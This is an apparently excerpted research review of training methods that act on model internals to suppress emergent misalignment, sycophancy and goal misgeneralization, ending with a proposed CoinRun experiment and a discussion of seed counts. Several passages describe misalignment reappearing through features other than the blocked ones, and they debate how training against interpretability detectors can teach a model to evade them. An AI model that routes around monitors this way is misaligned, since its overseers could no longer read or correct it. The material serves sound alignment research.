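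Riché and colleagues object to tests in which the wanted behaviour is narrow and the unwanted behaviour is broad, because a method that blocks all generalization will do well on them. They built nine training sets, each teaching two traits that would normally generalize. One set contained reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the researchers wanted the model to keep speaking French without becoming misaligned. Averaged over the nine sets, CAFT offered a worse trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than the best alternatives. The uncertainty was large and the ranking of methods varied between training sets, but the tenfold reduction on insecure code may not be typical.

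### BLOCK-EM

A designer can also leave a concept in place and only stop training from strengthening it. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, February 2026) does this with features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned, then looked for the features whose average strength had changed most on a set of 44 test prompts. For each candidate, they checked whether adding its direction made the original model misaligned and whether subtracting it repaired the misaligned one. They kept the 20 features that had the strongest effects without making the answers incoherent.

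They then fine-tuned the original model again alongside a frozen copy. If $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fall, the extra loss is

$$L_{\text{block}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^{\text{frozen}})^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^{\text{frozen}}-z_k)^2\Big],$$

where the average is over the tokens of the training answers. If a feature in $K^+$ has strength 2 in the frozen copy, raising it to 3 costs 1, and lowering it to 1 costs nothing.

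After ordinary fine-tuning on financial advice, 40% of answers to separate test questions were misaligned. A moderate weight on the extra loss reduced this to 21%. A very high weight reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing all the layers after the 20th worked better, leaving 3% of answers misaligned and adding little incoherence.

The same 20 features also worked when the training data contained other kinds of bad advice or insecure code. Across six domains, the method reduced misalignment by an average of 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. A variant with differently chosen features reduced misalignment by just over 97%. Penalising random features did not have this effect. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also got a better trade-off with BLOCK-EM than with a general penalty for departing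 from the original model's outputs, so BLOCK-EM does more than limit learning. They did not compare it with CAFT.

All of these results came from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze the later layers, so the model didn't need to change those layers to bypass the block. Replacing the layer 20 activations with the original model's during generation eliminated the misalignment again, so the relevant information was still passing through layer 20 in another form. A new search found more features there that could steer the model's behaviour, and blocking these along with the original features kept misalignment lower.

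This is a problem for using BLOCK-EM against an unknown proxy. To choose the features, the researchers needed a misaligned model, prompts that exposed its misalignment and a judge to score the answers. A designer who had the equivalent for CoinRun would already have levels in which the coin had been moved. CAFT requires less, because a person can recognise a suspicious concept without having seen it cause bad behaviour.

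### Adding the unwanted trait

Preventative steering seems to do the opposite of CAFT. It adds the unwanted direction to the activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. The directions are usually persona vectors, which represent traits such as sycophancy.

Adding a direction during training and removing it by projection can have similar results, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose fitting the training data requires an amount 1 of the trait, and the added vector supplies an amount $s$. The weights only have to learn the remaining $1-s$, which is what the model keeps when the vector is removed. If $s=0.4$, the model keeps 0.6 of the trait. If the designer instead subtracts the trait during training, so that $s=-0.5$, the weights learn 1.5 to compensate. Nadaf cites an experiment with this pattern, in which steering a model away from the misaligned persona during training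 raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. A projection avoids this because the weights can't compensate along a direction that is always set to zero.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the method on three models fine-tuned to be sycophantic or to make things up. Training without steering produced the trait in 89% to 100% of cases. At the highest steering strength, sycophancy fell to between 28% and 76%, but made-up content remained common. Steering against made-up content also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests in the HarmBench test, which had nothing to do with the trait:

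| Model | Made-up content with the strongest steering | Harmful compliance, without steering → with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The side effect was beneficial in this case, but it means the "hallucination" vector did more to restore refusals than to prevent hallucination. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and on Llama it slightly increased harmful compliance. General knowledge scores barely changed throughout, so checking them alone would not have revealed these effects. Each result comes from a single training run.

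Riché and colleagues replace the vector with an inoculation adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attach the adapter and keep it frozen during the main training, then discard it. On average, it suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than preventative steering did, but with the basic version the model also lost more of the wanted trait. A random adapter of the same size had no effect, so the suppression depended on the trait the adapter was trained to produce.

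### Rewarding a feature

A probe's output can also serve as a reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes this way to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT. One set of probes flagged claims that were probably false. The model then had to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and other probes scored how well it did. The researchers trained the probes to imitate a more capable model with web search, and estimated that using the probes for rewards cost about a ninetieth as much as using that model.

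The complete system made 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 points came from the model being more careful after corrections were inserted into its text as it wrote, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model made roughly 31% fewer false claims. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not become vaguer.

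The reward came from probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which processed the text that the trained model had produced. The trained model's own activations were not used to compute the reward, and no gradient passed through the probes. Strictly speaking, this method rewards outputs using another network's representations, rather than supervising the representations of the model being trained.

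### Matching activations across prompts

Activation consistency training doesn't need a named concept. The designer writes two versions of a prompt, $x$ and $\tilde x$, that should get the same answer. For example, $\tilde x$ might add that the user thinks the answer is B. Training then makes the activations for the second version match those for the first:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h(\tilde x)-\text{sg}(h(x))\rVert^2\big],$$

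where sg is a stop-gradient and the average runs over layers and shared tokens. Before training anything this way, the researchers behind *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) copied activations from the clean prompt into the model while it was answering the biased one. This made a small Gemma model avoid sycophancy 86% of the time, which suggested that training the activations to match could help.

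*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model to match activations with training it to give the same output. Matching activations worked well against sycophancy. But when a user rejected the model's answers up to 20 times in a row, all three versions of activation matching made its expressions of frustration worse, while matching outputs nearly eliminated them. Matching activations therefore isn't automatically more reliable than matching outputs, even though it acts closer to the cause of a behaviour.

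### Should anyone train on interpretability?

Many safety researchers want to use tools that read a model's internals to check whether it is deceptive or has the wrong goals. If the same tools shape its training, they may stop being good checks, because training directly against a detector can teach a model to avoid detection while keeping the behaviour. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

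Byrnes agrees with this objection for straightforward uses in language models but defends research on designs that separate beliefs from desires. If the detector reads only the part of a system that holds its beliefs, and the reward based on it changes only the system's desires, then no gradient directly pushes the beliefs into a form the detector can't read. Byrnes later corrected this argument, adding that reward can still reinforce an undetected form of the behaviour if the system happens to produce one. Today's language models don't cleanly separate beliefs from desires, though one reply suggests that gradient routing might help to create that separation.

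Goodfire, the company where Prasad and colleagues work, defends training on internals more broadly in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. The piece concedes that removing a concept from the gradient eventually fails if the data require that concept, because the model finds another way to express it. It proposes methods that don't work against what the data teach, and suggests using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing. The post *goodfire and training on interpretability* raises the usual objection. It grants that choosing which parts of a gradient to apply differs from penalising bad thoughts, but its author doesn't know whether the difference is enough.

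The experiments give each side some support. Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen one, but they caution that further training could change this. In BLOCK-EM, however, misalignment came back through features other than the original 20, so anyone relying on those 20 to monitor the model could have missed it. A new search could still find some of the other features, so the model was still partly readable, but the original 20 had become much less useful for monitoring.

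How long an intervention lasts depends largely on whether the model can fit the data equally well without the blocked concept. In the pronoun task, grammar explains every training example as well as the stereotype does, so once CAFT has pushed the model onto grammar, relearning the stereotype would improve the fit very little. But if a model is trained on bad advice and the blocked character helps to predict that advice, getting around the block would improve the fit at every further training step. Confounded training is more like the pronoun task, since the intended goal earns full reward by definition. This suggests that interventions on a proxy will last longer there, though nobody has run the long training needed to confirm it.

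### Changed answers and changed goals

The tasks with reversed cues are good evidence about dependence, because the intended rule and the proxy gave different answers at test time, and removing a concept during training changed which one the model followed. But choosing a pronoun is a classification task, so these tasks provide no evidence about pursuit.

The evidence from emergent misalignment is harder to interpret. A model that stops praising dictators may have stopped imitating a certain kind of character in conversation, which doesn't necessarily show what it would do with a long task and access to tools. Riché and colleagues came a little closer to testing this by having another model hold ten-turn conversations with their fine-tuned models to look for harmful behaviour. They then collected the most effective prompts and gave each one to every model. Their inoculation adapters performed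 well, but the final scores again came from single answers.

Good answers can also depend on the context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that common remedies, including training on added good examples, can leave a model that answers standard questions well but answers badly when a prompt resembles its earlier training. An agent on a long task produces many unusual contexts, so a clean score on 48 questions is weak evidence of how it will behave 50 steps in.

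These methods would also be harder to apply to a game agent. CAFT starts with a pretrained model that already represents both grammar and stereotypes, so removing one leaves the other available. A CoinRun agent trained from scratch may have no usable representation of the coin. If so, projecting out "right-hand end" would remove the proxy without leaving the coin as an alternative, and the agent might learn a different proxy or fail to learn the game. The maze agent is a better candidate, because its network represents the cheese and the path to the corner at least partly separately. An experimenter could train it further with the cheese always in the corner while projecting out the direction for the corner, then move the cheese and see where the agent goes.

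## Checking that the supervision changed the goal

Nobody appears to have published the most direct version of the CoinRun experiment, in which an agent learns to predict the coin's position and then plays levels where the coin has moved. The design below is therefore a proposal.

The most similar published work is on robot planners. These planners predict where each candidate series of actions would lead, then pick the series whose predicted outcome is closest, in the network's representation, to a picture of the goal. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, trained the representation to predict the positions of the robot's hand and of the cubes it had to stack. The success rate rose by 5 percentage points, from 30%. On two other tasks, predicting a position that didn't count towards success made no significant difference. The picture had already fixed the planner's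 goal, so the gain was in skill at reaching it. In CoinRun nothing supplies the goal separately, so similar supervision might affect which goal the agent learns.

### The agent and its comparison arms

The proposed design starts with the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained with the coin always beside the end wall. One convolutional network feeds both the agent's policy and its critic. The design adds a linear head that takes this network's output and predicts the distance from the agent to the coin whenever the coin is on the screen.

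The head also needs some frames from levels with moved coins, which can come from recorded play. These frames should be used only in the head's loss. If the agent also trained in those levels with the reward switched off, it would learn that touching a coin earns no reward.

| Arm | Extra training beyond reward on the original levels | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Coin head | Predict the coin's position | |
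| Reward only | None | The agent would have sought the coin anyway |
| Blocked coin head | Predict the coin's position, with a stop-gradient before the shared network | Adding a head had side effects |
| Decoy head | Predict the position of a small ornament that doesn't affect play | Learning to locate any small object is enough |
| Wall head | Predict the distance to the right-hand wall | Learning the layout of the level is enough |
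| Random coins | Earn reward in the levels with moved coins, without a head | The same levels would do as much good in ordinary training |

The blocked head may change the agent's behaviour even though the stop-gradient is meant to prevent this. Many training programs shrink the whole gradient when it gets too large, so a large error in the head can reduce the update to the shared network. The ornament has to appear in every arm's levels, and all the unblocked heads should train on the same frames.

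The random-coin arm is a strong baseline, since Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels (2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. To keep the labelling effort equal, the experimenter could give both arms 20, 200 and then 2,000 levels with moved coins. Any advantage from the head will probably appear at the smaller numbers. Choosing levels by regret, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did, might make the random-coin arm even stronger. For a robot, labelling a photograph may take much less effort than recording a demonstration, so equal effort could mean many more labels than demonstrations.

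### When the coin label teaches the wall

Let $x_c$, $x_w$ and $x_a$ be the horizontal positions of the coin, the wall and the agent, measured in tiles. In the original levels the coin stands one tile to the left of the wall, so

$$x_c-x_a=(x_w-x_a)-1.$$

The coin head's target is the wall head's target minus one. If the experimenter rescales each target to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as Hara and Suzuki do, the two targets become identical. With the same frames and seed, the two heads would then produce identical agents. Adding the coin's height doesn't help if the coin always rests on the ground beside the wall, because its height then matches the height of that ground.

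An agent trained this way could still learn to seek the coin if its network happened to compute the position from the coin's pixels. But the label "distance to the wall" would have worked equally well, so the coin-seeking would be due to the network's inductive biases, not the choice of label.

Levels with moved coins separate the targets, but a small number of them can be easy to ignore. Suppose that a share $r$ of the labelled frames have a moved coin, and that in those frames the coin is typically $D$ tiles from its usual place. A head that always gives the spot beside the wall has a mean squared error of

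$$rD^2.$$

With $r=0.02$ and $D=8$, a head that ignores the coin has a mean squared error of $rD^2=1.28$, equivalent to a typical error of 1.1 tiles, so it would look accurate. Scoring it only on frames with moved coins would reveal a typical error of 8 tiles. The experimenter can also draw half of each of the head's training batches from those frames, which raises the mean squared error for ignoring the coin from 1.28 to 32 during training without any new labels.

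Image classifiers can have this problem too. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, trained networks to name the playing cards in a picture. In one dataset, the two and four of hearts always appeared together. The networks named its cards with 99.99% accuracy, but maps of the relevant pixels mostly didn't highlight the right card. When the researchers chose the cards at random, accuracy was about the same (99.93%), and for most cards 70% to 80% of the positive relevance fell on the correct one.

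Relevance maps are only indirect evidence, but hiding parts of the image leads to a similar conclusion. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of bird photographs. Hiding the body part that a prediction was about changed the prediction by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. Training on more combinations of features made predictions less sensitive to irrelevant features. But even when the shapes in an artificial dataset varied independently, deliberately chosen changes elsewhere in the image could alter the predictions, and this got worse with more training.

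Moving the coins can also introduce new confounds. If the moved coins are always on ledges, the head may learn to locate ledges instead. Even if the head does locate the coin, training it changes only the representation, so a readout trained on confounded reward may still rely on the wall.

### Telling a new goal from a better representation

The experimenter needs three measurements, all on levels with moved coins.

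1. **Probe score.** Train a new probe for the coin's position at several layers, and test it on frames with moved coins.
2. **Causal edit.** Move the coin from a branch above the agent to one below it, changing nothing else in the image, and record whether the agent changes its route. Then leave the image alone and edit the activations so that the head's prediction moves by the same amount. Random edits of the same size provide a baseline.
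3. **Coin choice.** Put the coin at the end of a side branch, so that reaching it requires a detour, and compare how often the agent takes the detour when the coin is visible and when it is invisible. Longer detours test how much the agent will give up to reach the coin.

| Probe score | Route after the coin moves | Detours, visible minus invisible | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Follows the coin | Rises sharply | The goal changed |
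| Rises | Stays the same | No change | Better representation, same goal |
| Rises or stays the same | Stays the same | No change, but the agent gets more coins of both kinds | Better skill |
| High only on original frames | Stays the same | No change | The head learned the wall |

The results may also be mixed. For example, the agent's route might follow the coin in the image but not change when the activations are edited. In that case, the agent probably uses another copy of the information.

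An agent might also have the coin as its goal but be unable to turn back for it, because its training levels only required it to go right. To check this, the experimenter can give a copy of the agent a little rewarded practice with detours. If the copy learns them almost immediately, the agent probably had the necessary skill already.

Published results show why no single measurement is enough. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), removing a loss for predicting the agent's own position left a probe unable to recover that position better than chance. Such a loss can therefore determine what an agent encodes, but this result doesn't show which goal the agent pursues. In *ColorGrid* (2025), a loss for predicting the current goal helped agents that rarely encountered a reward learn to collect the right blocks and avoid the others. Reward already favoured those blocks, so this was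 a gain in skill rather than a change of goal. When Hara and Suzuki trained a planner with a frozen encoder called V-JEPA 2 to predict the hand's position, the error in that position fell from 1.18 cm to 0.58 cm, but the success rate also fell from 29.5% to 24.4%.

Averages can also hide a change in behaviour. In Hara and Suzuki's stacking task, some trials only required the hand to move, while others also required it to move a cube. Training a planner to predict only the hand's position raised success on the hand-only trials by 5.9 points and lowered it on the others by 8.2. Predicting only the cubes' positions lowered success on the hand-only trials by 7.9 points and raised it on the others by 6.8. Overall success didn't change significantly in either case. Each label seems to have made the planner favour the part of the task it described, though the researchers don't know the mechanism.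 A CoinRun experiment should therefore report results for coins on the agent's usual route separately from those for coins that require a detour.

The critic's estimates can't replace these tests. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic and the policy had learned different proxies, so a head could make the critic assign high value to coins without making the agent go to them.

### How many seeds are enough

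Testing one agent on thousands of levels measures that agent's behavior precisely, but estimating how often the method works requires more training runs. The experimenter should decide in advance what counts as a successful run, such as taking the detour at least 50 percentage points more often when the coin is visible.

If each run succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ runs all succeed with probability $p^n$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

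$$p_{\min}=0.05^{1/n}.$$

The table also includes two cases with one failure, where the same reasoning uses the probability of at least that many successes.

| Successful runs | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

So a method that fails more often than it works could still succeed in all three of three runs. The 2-of-3 row corresponds to the task-scrubbing result for π0.5, where one seed kept the shortcut.

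*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) also treats each seed as a success or a failure, and gives a 95% interval of 92.9% to 100% when all 50 seeds succeed. It uses Wilson's approximation, which is fine for 50 seeds but sets the lower bound too high for three. When 3 of 3 seeds succeed, the Wilson interval starts at 44%, while the exact two-sided interval starts at 29%.

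Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) advise in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims and that even 30 can be too few. In one of their examples, about 5% of runs failed badly. At that rate, ten runs would include none of these failures about 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$.

Average scores can also hide failures. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO, the algorithm used to train the CoinRun agent, 100 times on each of 59 tasks. The distribution of scores often had a long tail or two peaks. On one task, 30% of the runs failed, and their scores fell more than one standard deviation from the mean. A confidence interval for the mean would be even narrower, and it shrinks with more runs even if the agents vary just as much. Plotting one point per seed avoids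 this problem.

Hara and Suzuki trained one of their stacking models with three seeds, and the gains were 11.4, 3.7 and 1.4 points, a mean of 5.5. With only three runs, the standard formula that Patterson and colleagues give produces a 95% interval from about −7.5 to 18.5. Resampling the runs (bootstrapping) wouldn't help much, since *Position* (2024) found bootstrap intervals untrustworthy with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment.

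Comparing two arms takes more seeds than showing that one of them usually works. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the number of seeds affects the risk of a false positive and of missing a real difference. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a common approximation for the number of seeds per arm is

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

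which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Distinguishing 50% from 90% takes about 17 seeds per arm, while distinguishing 80% from 90% takes about 196. If the coin head and random coins both work well, the experiment probably won't show which is better.

Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 GPU hours per run, so six arms would take 1,800 GPU hours with ten seeds per arm and 10,620 with 59. In mazes as small as those of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, at 40 GPU minutes per run, 59 seeds per arm would take only 236 GPU hours, so it would make sense to try the design there first.

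### Choosing the weight on the head's loss

Because the experimenter has to tune the weight $\lambda$ on levels with moved coins, it is easy to mistake luck for an effect. Suppose the head does nothing, and 20% of runs count as successes anyway. If the experimenter tries ten weights with three seeds each, the chance that at least one weight succeeds in two or more of its three runs is

$$1-(1-0.104)^{10}\approx0.67.$$

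Patterson and colleagues call this maximisation bias. They recommend choosing the setting with one set of seeds and then measuring its performance with new ones. Each arm should also get the same number of settings to try, because an arm with more attempts is more likely to produce a good result by chance.

New seeds only partly solve the problem if the levels stay the same. Hara and Suzuki used their evaluation trials to compare three weights for predicting the hand's position. The lowest weight, 0.03, raised success by 5.25 points, and the highest, 1, lowered it by 1.3. Gerigk and colleagues' weights for task scrubbing have a similar weakness.

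In CoinRun, the experimenter could tune on levels where the coin is halfway along the usual route and keep the levels with side branches for the final test. The tuning levels also count towards the labelling effort, so the random-coin arm should be able to train on them.

### Checks before crediting the head

Suppose the coin head passes these tests with new seeds. Four further checks would show how far the result extends.

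1. **Train for longer.** Reward may level off long before the agent's goal stops changing, so the experimenter should measure coin choice at several points and continue well past the usual 200 million steps. One copy of the agent should keep the head, and another should continue on reward alone. Misalignment returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their language models for longer, but Brown and Young found that agents kept some early preferences through later training on another goal. Either could happen here.

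2. **Separate the coin from a second proxy.** Someone who isn't involved in tuning could put a small flag beside the coin in every training level, including those with moved coins. At test, the flag and the coin would be on different branches. The head's labels fit the flag as well as the coin, so an agent that passed every earlier test might still go to the flag. If it does, the supervision replaced one proxy with another.

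3. **Try unfamiliar objects.** Like Brown and Young, the experimenter could test the agent on objects that never appeared in training. Pairing the coin with a yellow square or a grey disc would check whether the agent is seeking coins or anything yellow or round.

4. **Measure ordinary performance.** A head with a large weight could make the agent worse at dodging enemies. On the original levels, the experimenter should record how often the agent finishes, dies or gets stuck. On the test levels, they should record whether it reaches the coin first, the end first or neither, since an agent that dies early avoids the end of the level without preferring the coin. Time limits matter too. Patterson and colleagues found that ending episodes early made one algorithm look better and more consistent, because it hid how long some agents stayed stuck. A short limit in CoinRun could also count an agent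 that was slowly working its way back to the coin as one that had ignored it.
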